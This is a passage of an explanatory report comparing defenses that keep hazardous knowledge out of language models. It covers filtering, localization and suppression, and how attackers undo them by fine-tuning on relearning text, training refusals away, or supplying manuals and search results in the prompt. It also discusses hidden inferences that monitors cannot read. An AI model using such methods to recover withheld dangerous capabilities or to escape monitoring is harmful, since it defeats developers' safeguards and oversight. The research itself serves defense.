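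The developers reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In one model this was 1 of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. Text labeled as forget-domain runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights. Some of the text labeled harmless runs through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the model normally. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

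Mislabeled text ends up in the normal group. To test its effect, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model of 64 million weights trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish unlabeled. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. With a filter, by contrast, the model learns in full from any document that slips through.

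Shilov and colleagues think that localization reinforces itself. The labeled Spanish builds up Spanish ability in the reserved weights early on, so the model already relies on those weights when it later sees unlabeled Spanish, and most of the update falls there. To check this, they switched off the special treatment and measured how strongly each kind of text pushed on each set of weights. Spanish pushed mostly on the reserved ones. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. However, these are all tiny models, and Spanish is far easier to tell apart from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

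In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. They compared localization with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, the model trained with localization had less biology knowledge than either filtered model, but it required roughly 5 percent more compute.

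Localization's advantage over filtering mostly disappeared when the models were retrained on biology text. Recovering the unfiltered model's loss on biology took 92 million tokens of that text after either localization or the strict filter, 85 million after the weak filter and 13 million after RMU. Localization was ahead of the strict filter only for the first 150 of 350 retraining steps. Its clearest benefit is therefore that developers can label text less carefully and keep more of the neighboring subjects. It also yields two models from one training run, because a developer can give trusted users the version with the reserved weights intact.

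### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The text that a filter removes can also serve as a negative example. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens, from educational web text. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method, DETER, takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical quarter of the removed text, at three to five times the usual learning rate. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary steps keep repairing the damage. The extra steps add about 2 percent to the compute of pretraining.

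At 1.03 billion weights, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of PubMed text to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The damage elsewhere was modest. The suppressed model's loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's. Its loss on biology exam questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

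Missing knowledge alone can't explain the twentyfold gain. For the models with 521 million weights, filtering raised the loss on PubMed by 0.23 over the unfiltered model, and suppression raised it by 11.10. A model that had only been trained without medical data would have a loss near the lower figure. The suppressed model actively avoids medical words, as models do after RMU, and an attacker can quickly undo that kind of avoidance. DETER differs in that relearning stays slower even after the avoidance is gone. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens on their largest model, the DETER model's loss on medical questions stayed above that of the model with filtering alone, though by then a model with token filtering had caught up with the DETER model.

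A high loss on medical text before the attack was a poor guide to how well a model resisted relearning. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing one set of averages between ordinary steps and suppression steps with keeping separate sets. In a model of 224 million weights, sharing raised the medical loss by 25.23, while separate averages raised it by 8.11. But relearning took 3.35 times as much text with separate averages as with filtering alone, and only 2.47 times as much with shared averages. Sharing also severely damaged the model's performance on biology. Six other ways of suppressing the medical text, including one that stops suppressing a word once it is no more likely than chance, gave a worse tradeoff between resistance and general ability than plain gradient ascent.

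### Relearning cost as a share of pretraining

A relearning cost of 0.10 million tokens means little without some idea of how much text the model had already read. If R is the number of relearning tokens and N the number of weights, and developers pretrain on about 20 tokens per weight, then

share = R / (20 · N)

Pretraining for the largest model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments takes 20 × 1.03 billion, or 20.6 billion, tokens. Filtering alone delayed relearning by 0.10 million tokens, about 0.0005 percent of pretraining. Suppression raised that to about 0.010 percent. The table gives the same shares for the other model sizes, calculated from the figures Glarou and Jaggi report.

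| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13M (0.0058%) | 0.16M | 0.17M | 0.39M (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12M (0.0027%) | 0.18M | 0.17M | 0.47M (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12M (0.0012%) | 0.18M | 0.16M | 1.58M (0.015%) |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10M (0.0005%) | 0.23M | 0.15M | 2.09M (0.010%) |

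The small numbers in the table are coarse because each step of the attack takes 40,960 tokens. A value of 0.10 million is two or three steps, or about fifty passages of 2,048 tokens. Filtering alone and filtering followed by RMU differ by about one step. The attack needed around fifty steps against suppression at the largest size, so suppression's lead there is real, but fifty steps is still very little training.

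### How 305 million and 0.10 million can both be right

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, equal to 0.055 percent of their pretraining. That is about a hundred times the share that Glarou and Jaggi measured for filtering alone, and three thousand times as many tokens. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model recovered. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at the end of a fixed budget with the filtered models still behind, so 305 million is a lower bound on the tokens needed for relearning, at least for the attacks they tried.

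The bigger difference is in how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on PubMed papers, where the filtered model with 521 million weights started only 0.23 behind, meaning it gave the true next token about a fifth less probability than the unfiltered model did. A model can close a gap like that partly by learning the style of medical papers, such as their stock phrases, section headings and ways of reporting statistics. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so it had no special practice with PubMed's style. The attacker trained the filtered model on PubMed itself, which gave it that practice in the first few steps.

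Glarou and Jaggi's results support this reading. When the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, they also tested it on medical questions. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 higher after it. By PubMed loss, the model had fully relearned medicine, but it was no better at answering medical questions than before the attack. O'Brien and colleagues scored models on questions about specific facts, which is much closer to the test on medical questions.

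The Wikipedia experiment fits the same explanation. The unfiltered model had already read about 137 million tokens of the kind of biology articles that Shilov and colleagues later used for testing, so the attacker gained nothing from teaching it the style. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens to catch up, equal to 2.5 percent of pretraining. That is about two-thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model had read.

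The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the attack to each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report one learning rate for all their fine-tuning and say that other attacks would probably recover more. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model, changing the training algorithm for both pretraining and the attack raised the number of tokens needed for relearning from 0.13 to 0.27 million. RMU, which leaves most knowledge in the weights, took 13 million tokens to reverse on Wikipedia and about 0.15 million on PubMed, so some of the difference between the two studies' results is unrelated to filtering. Token counts for relearning can therefore be compared within one study, but hardly at all between studies.

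The question-answering measure is more relevant to misuse. It suggests that filtering lasts much longer than 0.10 million tokens, but doesn't show that it lasts 305 million tokens against a well-tuned attack.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found two trends that seem to conflict. Between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, whether documents or tokens were filtered. But larger models also needed less relearning text in proportion to their pretraining. In the table above, that share drops more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest for filtering alone.

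Both trends follow from the larger model being a better learner. With more pretraining, an unfiltered model gets steadily better at medicine because its text includes medicine. A filtered model improves slowly at medicine, so the gap grows. But the filtered model also gets better at everything else, including English, chemistry, statistics and picking up patterns from few examples, and these abilities make new medical text easy to absorb.

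For an attacker who has to find the text, the number of tokens needed matters more than their share of pretraining. For filtering, that number barely changed, going from 0.13 million to 0.10 million while pretraining grew ninefold. So filtering became at most slightly easier to reverse as models grew, though the growing slowdown might lead a developer to expect it to become harder. Only for suppression did the number of tokens rise substantially in these experiments. It grew more than fivefold but stayed between 0.010 and 0.017 percent of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their four sizes don't establish a trend for larger models or for other subjects.

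Better learners also learn more from the hazardous text that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter that misses a fixed fraction of hazardous text lets through ten times as much when the corpus is ten times larger. If missed documents act like planted ones, filters will have to become more accurate as corpora grow just to remain as effective. Rathi and Radford say the slowdown could shrink again in very capable models. Their largest model is too small to settle the question, and O'Brien and colleagues trained all of their models at 6.9 billion weights, so their results can't show a trend with size.

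### The supply of text to relearn from

Computing power is not much of an obstacle to relearning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They hope instead that suitable training text will be hard to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, so they infer that a good fine-tuning set on a hazardous subject might cost tens of thousands and require expertise. WMDP is also a harmless proxy, and text that is actually dangerous would be harder to assemble because few people could write or recognize it.

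How much protection the scarcity of text gives depends on how many tokens an attacker needs, which is disputed. If the attacker needs hundreds of millions, scarcity is a serious barrier for a narrow subject, because that much good text may not exist. If the attacker needs only 2.09 million, the number it took to reverse suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, about a thousand passages would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues made two passes over the same 24,453 documents, so their attack doesn't show whether fewer, better documents would have worked faster. They say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what fine-tuning on it achieves.

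Scarcity also protects some knowledge more than others. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their filter removed, but most of those came from a web corpus, and removing a page from training doesn't remove it from the web. Scarcity gives the most protection to knowledge that only a few laboratories hold and have never published, but a filter adds little there, since a model could hardly have learned such knowledge from web text. Material that is public but scattered falls in between, because an attacker has to collect what pretraining would otherwise have included.

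None of the four research groups tested a dangerous skill. Three of them measured mainly how well a model predicts text, and O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to factual questions. Biology made up almost 4 percent of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues say that a hazardous subject would probably be much rarer. A rare, narrow subject might take less text to teach than medicine does, or it might depend on practical know-how that text conveys badly. If it does depend on such know-how, a model could match one trained on unfiltered data on every test question and still be of little help in a laboratory.

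## Learning a missing skill from a prompt, a manual or a search

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still use in-context learning to teach it a missing skill, by pasting in an explanation, worked examples or a whole manual, or by letting a search tool fetch them. The model won't have the skill in the next conversation unless it gets the text again.

### Why filtering leaves the ability to learn intact

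A language model learns to use its prompt during ordinary pretraining. It predicts each token from the earlier text in the same document, so training rewards it both for knowing facts about the world and for using what the document has already stated. For example, a contract might name a ship, the *Marigold*, on its first page and again on its ninth. General knowledge doesn't help a model predict that name. If a model that ignores the first page gives "Marigold" a probability of one in ten thousand on the ninth page, its loss on that token is 9.2. If a model that uses the first page gives it a probability of one half, its loss is 0.7.

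Models learn to pick up new terms from a passage and apply them by training on texts such as textbooks that introduce their own notation, rulebooks for games and novels with invented characters. A filter that removes virology papers leaves these texts in place, so the finished model lacks the virology but can still learn from an unfamiliar passage. Developers couldn't remove this ability without ruining the model, since users rely on it when they paste in a document and ask questions about it.

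How much learning from a prompt can make up for missing training depends on what the prompt contains and how well the model learns from it. The easiest case is a prompt with a passage that contains the answer.

### Reading the answer from a passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested this case by giving their filtered models an exam in two versions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP forget-domain documents. Each question was supposed to have a single right answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

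The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model, so they could still read about a subject they had not learned. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of the subject, does so even when the text is in the prompt. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking tended not to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it. But that protection failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before the open-book exam, and no combination of defenses withstood both attacks together.

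The researchers also tried putting 16 practice questions with answers in the prompt before the WMDP questions. Filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, but models with circuit breaking scored lower still, and models with both defenses resisted the attack. Filtering worked better on the version of the test that doesn't show the answer choices, so the practice questions probably taught the filtered models more about test-taking than about biology.

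A model can pass the open-book exam by reading carefully, without learning to do anything new. Every question comes with the one abstract that answers it, and a nonexpert is supposed to be able to find the answer there easily. The exam doesn't test whether a model can find the right documents, notice where they disagree and fill in the steps that published papers leave out, all of which someone planning an attack would have to do.

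O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could use the search tool directly, so they expect the model to add little when a search can supply the harmful information. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when the information is spread over hundreds of technical papers. A strong model can read them all, work out what they have in common and explain it to a novice who couldn't follow any of them. The model's contribution would then come from general abilities that filtering deliberately preserves.

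A model's ability to learn from its prompt can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter a sensitive subject out of its model's training data and keep the material in a separate database that the model may consult only when working for trusted users.

### Learning Python from a few example programs

Learning from examples is harder than finding an answer, because the model has to work out a rule and apply it to a new case. Talkie, the vintage model whose training text ends in 1930, is a good model to test this on because that text predates digital computers and programming languages. Levine and colleagues tested it and a series of other vintage models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and an English description of what it should do, and tests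 check the model's code. The prompt also contained several other randomly chosen Python functions.

Their measure, *pass@100*, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in 100 attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

When p is 1 percent, this comes to 63 percent, and when p is 0.1 percent, it is still almost 10 percent. The measure can therefore detect ability too weak to be of any practical use.

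For each vintage model, the researchers trained a modern one with the same architecture on web text, which includes code. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though their scores rose slowly but steadily over a roughly thousandfold range of training compute. Levine and colleagues show both sets of results on a chart that runs only to about 25 percent, so the modern models weren't strong programmers either.

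Talkie seems to be weak at programming mostly because its training text lacked code, and only partly because it is a weaker model in general. On tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, it scored about as well as its modern twin, a model with the same design and training compute. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that make no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halved that gap. The poor quality of its training text also held Talkie back. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on old pages transcribed by conventional scanning software achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained with the same compute on human transcriptions of those pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

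All the correct programs were about as simple as the cipher decoder, which differs by a single character from the encoder in the prompt. Levine and colleagues take the decoder as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that copied the encoder with occasional random errors could also produce the decoder at least once in 100 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if talkie made the right change much more often than equally small wrong ones, which pass@100 doesn't measure.

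Far more exposure to code nearly closes the gap between talkie and its twin. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of automated software work. Over five runs, the model solved an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or 4.48 percent. Talkie's twin, after the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75 percent over three runs, and the spread between runs is large enough that the true difference could be very small. This is relearning, not in-context learning, and both models are poor programmers. But it suggests that a model with no background in computing can learn programming about as well as one with it, given far more material than a handful of random functions in a prompt.

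Larger vintage models would show whether the slow gain continues. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their page still listed it as planned. *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well language models represent the past, tested the 13-billion-weight talkie and nothing larger from the series. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

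Other vintage models are smaller and weaker than talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 43.3 percent on easy school science questions, where guessing scores about 25 percent. On the same questions, talkie scored 55.8 percent, a model with 3.29 billion weights and a cutoff of 1900 scored 36.7 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion weights, scored 77.4 percent. Size probably doesn't explain all the differences between the vintage models, because text up to a later cutoff also includes more science.

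*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites earlier research that found that ordinary models also do worse on text written after their training period ends. Making the models larger does not fix this on its own, and even further pretraining on newer text recovered only part of the loss across eight tasks.

Talkie is a poor guide to what a strong modern model could learn from a prompt. In *Chronologic*, the instruction-following version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, even though the study is about the past, which is all that talkie trained on. Kimi K3, a large modern model, scored 94.4. Talkie is also missing much more than a filtered model would be. Developers who removed Python from a modern model's training data would presumably leave in mathematics, logic and other programming languages, and the model could use all of them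 to understand a few example programs. Talkie had only arithmetic, algebra and the English descriptions to work from.

### Learning a language from one grammar book

A manual contains explanations as well as examples. The best-known test of learning from one uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Nobody deliberately withheld Kalamang from training, but the effect is much the same because a model can hardly have learned it there. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models material from several hundred pages of linguists' reference works on the language and asked them to translate sentences between Kalamang and English (*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, 2023).

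They scored the translations with *chrF*, which counts how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Let P be the share of the sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the sequences in the reference that also occur in the model's translation. Then

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where β is usually 2, which gives R more weight than P. The scale runs from 0 to 100. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. A year later, Google's report on Gemini 1.5, a model that could take in the whole set of materials in one prompt, described its translations into Kalamang as similar in quality to those of a person who had learned from the same content.

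The original experiment didn't settle whether the models learned from the grammar book's explanations or from its example sentences and their translations, so it isn't clear evidence that a model can acquire a complex skill from a textbook. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences, and there was no evidence that the models made effective use of the explanations when translating. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data. The researchers also trained a conventional translation model on the example sentences, and it did about as well as a large language model with the book in its prompt.

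The explanations did help models analyze the language, although it was the examples that helped them translate it. When Aycock and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to label the grammatical parts of words, a prompt that summarized the language's grammatical features worked best.

If the same holds for dangerous skills, a textbook in the prompt would help less than a set of worked cases, and worked cases of a dangerous procedure are probably scarcer than textbooks on the science behind it. That would make filtering more useful than the open-book exam suggests. The analogy is loose, though, because translating into an unfamiliar language requires hundreds of small choices about words and endings at once, while a written procedure lists its steps in order. The findings are also from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before they answer may be able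 to look up a rule, apply it and check the result.

### Learning rules by trial and error

A model can also learn from experience, if the software around it lets it act and records what happens. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures this with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The games that count toward the official score aren't public, so a model is unlikely to have read the solutions in pretraining, and success depends mainly on learning during play.

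Scores rose quickly in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, the best score by a leading model was under 1 percent. The foundation measured 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different *harness*, the software that passes each game's state to the model, carries out its moves and manages what stays in the prompt. The 62.7 percent score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, while the 99.9 percent score came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the prompt. The gain is due to the software, so only the standard score is comparable with the earlier ones. The higher score may be more relevant to someone trying to bring out a missing skill, however, because a model that learns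 by trial and error has to keep track of what it has tried, and an attacker is free to build whatever harness does this best.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a favorable setting for learning. Each has a few rules, mistakes do little harm, and the result of a move is visible at once. Growing a virus or building a device requires equipment and gives slow, ambiguous feedback, so a high score on the games doesn't show that a model could learn laboratory work in the same way. The results do make it hard to argue that current models can only repeat their training data, and they show how much in-context learning has improved since the filtering experiments, which used much weaker models.

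### Whether filtering stops working in more capable models

Models that learn better may eventually undo the benefit of filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling. A filtered model's ability on the missing subject, compared with an unfiltered model's, would fall as models grow and then rise again once they become capable enough. Rathi and Radford suggest that a capable model might learn the subject from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt, which a search tool could supply.

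A prompt and traces of a skill in the training data could also work together. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, was trained on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, such as a quotation in an English sentence. Those scraps were enough for researchers to get basic French from the model with a suitable prompt, though neither the scraps nor the prompt alone would have taught it much French.

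Rathi and Radford's filtered models showed no sign of learning from the prompt in this way. When a question contained medical words, the models trained with token filtering often repeated those words but almost always misused them. But these models were small, and a question offers much less to learn from than a manual.

The experiments on filtering can't settle the conjecture, because they used small models or a single size. The compute slowdown can't settle it either. It compares losses on medical text with no manual in the prompt, so it could keep growing even as a manual became more effective. A proper test would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, give each the same manual and track the gap between them. Talkie and its relatives come closest, with pairs of models at several sizes and examples in the prompt. The vintage models improved with scale but remained far behind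 their counterparts, so any upturn lies beyond 13 billion weights, at least when the missing knowledge is the whole of computing.

Rathi and Radford think that filtering would still be useful if the upturn came. A model that already has a skill can answer a dangerous question in a line or two, whereas a model that has to work from search results must reason about the subject at length. The company running the model can check that reasoning with automatic monitors, which are harder to fool when they have much more to read than the question alone. This is a good argument for models that a company runs on its own service, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a monitor.

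A company can also train a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that token filtering makes refusal easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. But the token-filtered model had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach it to help with one and refuse the other. An attacker with the weights could also train the refusals away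 before supplying the manual.

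## Inferring withheld facts from hints left in the training data

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave enough evidence to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* gives the example of a dangerous biology fact that developers delete from the training text, while leaving in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols that hint at it. If a model can piece such hints together during training, it will have learned the fact by the time training ends, without anyone retraining it or supplying a manual.

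### Ruling out leakage

When a model can state a fact that its developers withheld, the simplest explanation is that the fact leaked into its training data. Talkie, whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list three of his New Deal laws, though it misdated two of them. A shrewd reader in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have worked out the name of the Agricultural Adjustment Act from old newspapers.

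Levine and colleagues explain that some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. Recent transcription software built on AI models reads old pages more accurately than conventional software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

GPT-2's basic French, which Rathi and Radford mention, was leakage too, since it came from stray French phrases in English documents. To study inference, researchers therefore need a fact that no document could have stated. They usually make up names, so that the connection between a name and what it stands for exists only in the experiment.

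### Naming a city from its distances

Out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training text that are missing from the prompt, became a research subject in 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the first experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. The model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. The training text stated directly that Pangolin speaks German, but in *inductive* out-of-context reasoning, the subject of *Connecting the Dots*, no single document states the fact and the model has to infer it from many documents.

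The researchers define the test using a hidden value z. They generate training documents d₁, …, dₙ that each depend on z without revealing it, and fine-tune a model on them. They then ask the model questions that also depend on z but look nothing like the documents, without including any of the documents in the prompt. The model can do well only if it learned z during training.

In the best-known of their five tasks, z is a place. The researchers gave five large cities random labels, so that Paris became "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers, about 5,000 per labeled city. Each was about the distance or compass direction between the labeled city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify a labeled city from a famous neighbor. The researchers also changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200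 km and rounded it, so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorized.

Very few distances are needed to fix a location. Each one places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known city. Suppose that the unknown city is 9,400 km from Quito and 6,100 km from Kampala, which both lie almost exactly on the equator. For a known city on the equator at longitude L, the distance d to a point at latitude φ and longitude λ satisfies

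cos(d / R) = cos φ · cos(λ − L)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Quito is at 78.5° west and Kampala at 32.6° east, so

cos φ · cos(λ + 78.5°) = 0.095

cos φ · cos(λ − 32.6°) = 0.576

Dividing one equation by the other removes φ and gives a longitude of about 3.2° east. The latitude is then about 48.7°, either north or south. The northern point is about 70 km from the center of Paris, and the southern one is in the South Atlantic. One more distance is enough to choose between them. An example document in *Connecting the Dots* gives the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, which matches the northern point. The southern point is only about 10,300 km from Sydney.

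The random errors mostly cancel over the 500 known cities that the researchers used for each label, so someone who combined all the distances properly could locate the unknown city to within roughly 10 km.

GPT-3.5 did not write out any such calculation, because the researchers trained it only to predict the answers. The easiest way for the model to fit the training data was probably to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris, because it already stored rough distances from Paris to other places. When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. On five-choice questions about the local food, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

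This success depended partly on the choice of famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby places in Turkey. A withheld technical detail is more likely to be obscure than famous, so this bias toward famous answers would often lead a model to the wrong one.

### Coins, functions and parities

In the coin task, each training document depended on one flip of a named coin. Two of the four coins were fair, and two were biased by the same amount in opposite directions. The favored side came up 70 percent of the time in half of the training runs and 80 percent in the other half. Telling these two biases apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model can't succeed by remembering a few documents. All the models rated 80 percent as more likely, but those trained on 80 percent did so with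 more confidence. By comparing these confidence levels, the researchers correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights contained information about the bias, but simply asking a model for it would have revealed little.

The models' success on functions was erratic. GPT-3.5 could write the definition of x − 1 about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run it could define x + 883, which probably appeared in few of the programs it was trained on. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

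In the parity task, every hidden value is 0 or 1, and each document gives the remainder after dividing the sum of several values by 2. A single document about two or more values reveals none of them, but a few documents together can. If X1 + X2 + X3 leaves 1 and X1 + X2 also leaves 1, then X3 must be 0. If X2 + X3 leaves 0, then X2 is also 0, so X1 is 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent.

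The last task removes the names. Each document shows three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without indicating which function it is or that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, but it was poor at choosing the right pair of functions from a list, though better than chance. A model can therefore learn a pattern well enough to use it without being able to describe it.

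GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. They left out the functions task because of the cost. On three of the four, the two models did equally well at the training task, so GPT-4's advantage was in drawing conclusions from what it had learned. This suggests that larger models infer more, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model then failed completely at cities, coins and parities. It did better than chance on functions, but still worse than after fine-tuning. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used as many as 32,000 relevant documents, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing about those in its prompt. A current model that could do the geometry step by step would probably find Paris from a short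 list of distances. Still, the result shows that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorized the documents and worked out the answer when asked, because it couldn't do so even with documents in its prompt.

*Connecting the Dots* concludes that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where they would matter for safety. The fine-tuning data consisted almost entirely of hints, with thousands for each hidden fact, all in much the same form. In pretraining, the hints about a withheld fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, though the researchers point out that the variety of pretraining text could make inference easier. They didn't test how few hints are enough, which a developer would need to know to decide how strict a filter should be.

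### Joining two facts learned separately

A withheld fact may also follow from just two stated ones. If a model has learned that one person was born in 2000 and that a second person was born in the same year as the first, it has enough information to infer the second person's birth year. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with made-up names in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights until it could repeat at least 90 percent of the stated facts, then asked it for birth years it had to infer. It was right 5 percent of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. With both facts in the prompt, it was right every time. Placing the two facts next to each other in the same training document raised accuracy only to 6 percent. Four other models, none larger than 13 billion weights,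 gave similar results.

These failures are consistent with the Paris result. Treating City 50337 as Paris made thousands of documents about it easier to predict. But a model can memorize two facts about birth years without combining them, so training doesn't push it to. It has to combine them when someone asks the question, and it can do very little computation if it answers without writing out its reasoning.

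*Two-step latent reasoning* means joining two facts without writing anything down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and Korbak (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The models couldn't join two invented facts, but they could sometimes join an invented fact to one they had learned in pretraining. This fits the food questions about City 50337, where the label was invented but everything about French cooking came from pretraining. This case is also more worrying for filtering, because a model can combine a hint that survives the filter with all of its general knowledge. The models also succeeded when the two facts had appeared together in training, which Hu, Gao and colleagues' models could not do. Balesni and Korbak say it is unclear how the ability changes with model size.

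A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to combine the facts in a single step, because it can write down the first fact, which then becomes part of its prompt. Hu, Gao and colleagues trained their model to recall the relevant facts in writing before answering. On questions about whether two people were born in the same year, its accuracy rose from about 51 percent, roughly chance, to 93.5 percent. Training on 10,000 examples of the correct inference, without the written recall, raised accuracy only to 56 percent.

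The model must still be able to recall the facts. When a question depended on knowing who shared a birth year with XenoGlimmer, the model never recalled the right person, and its answers stayed near chance. Hu, Gao and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". Letting a model reason in text therefore largely removes the limit on combining facts, but may not remove the limit on recalling them. A larger model that can search its memory in several ways might do better than these small ones.

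*Connecting the Dots* treats the inferences a model makes during training as a problem for oversight because they leave no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Working back from behavior to its description

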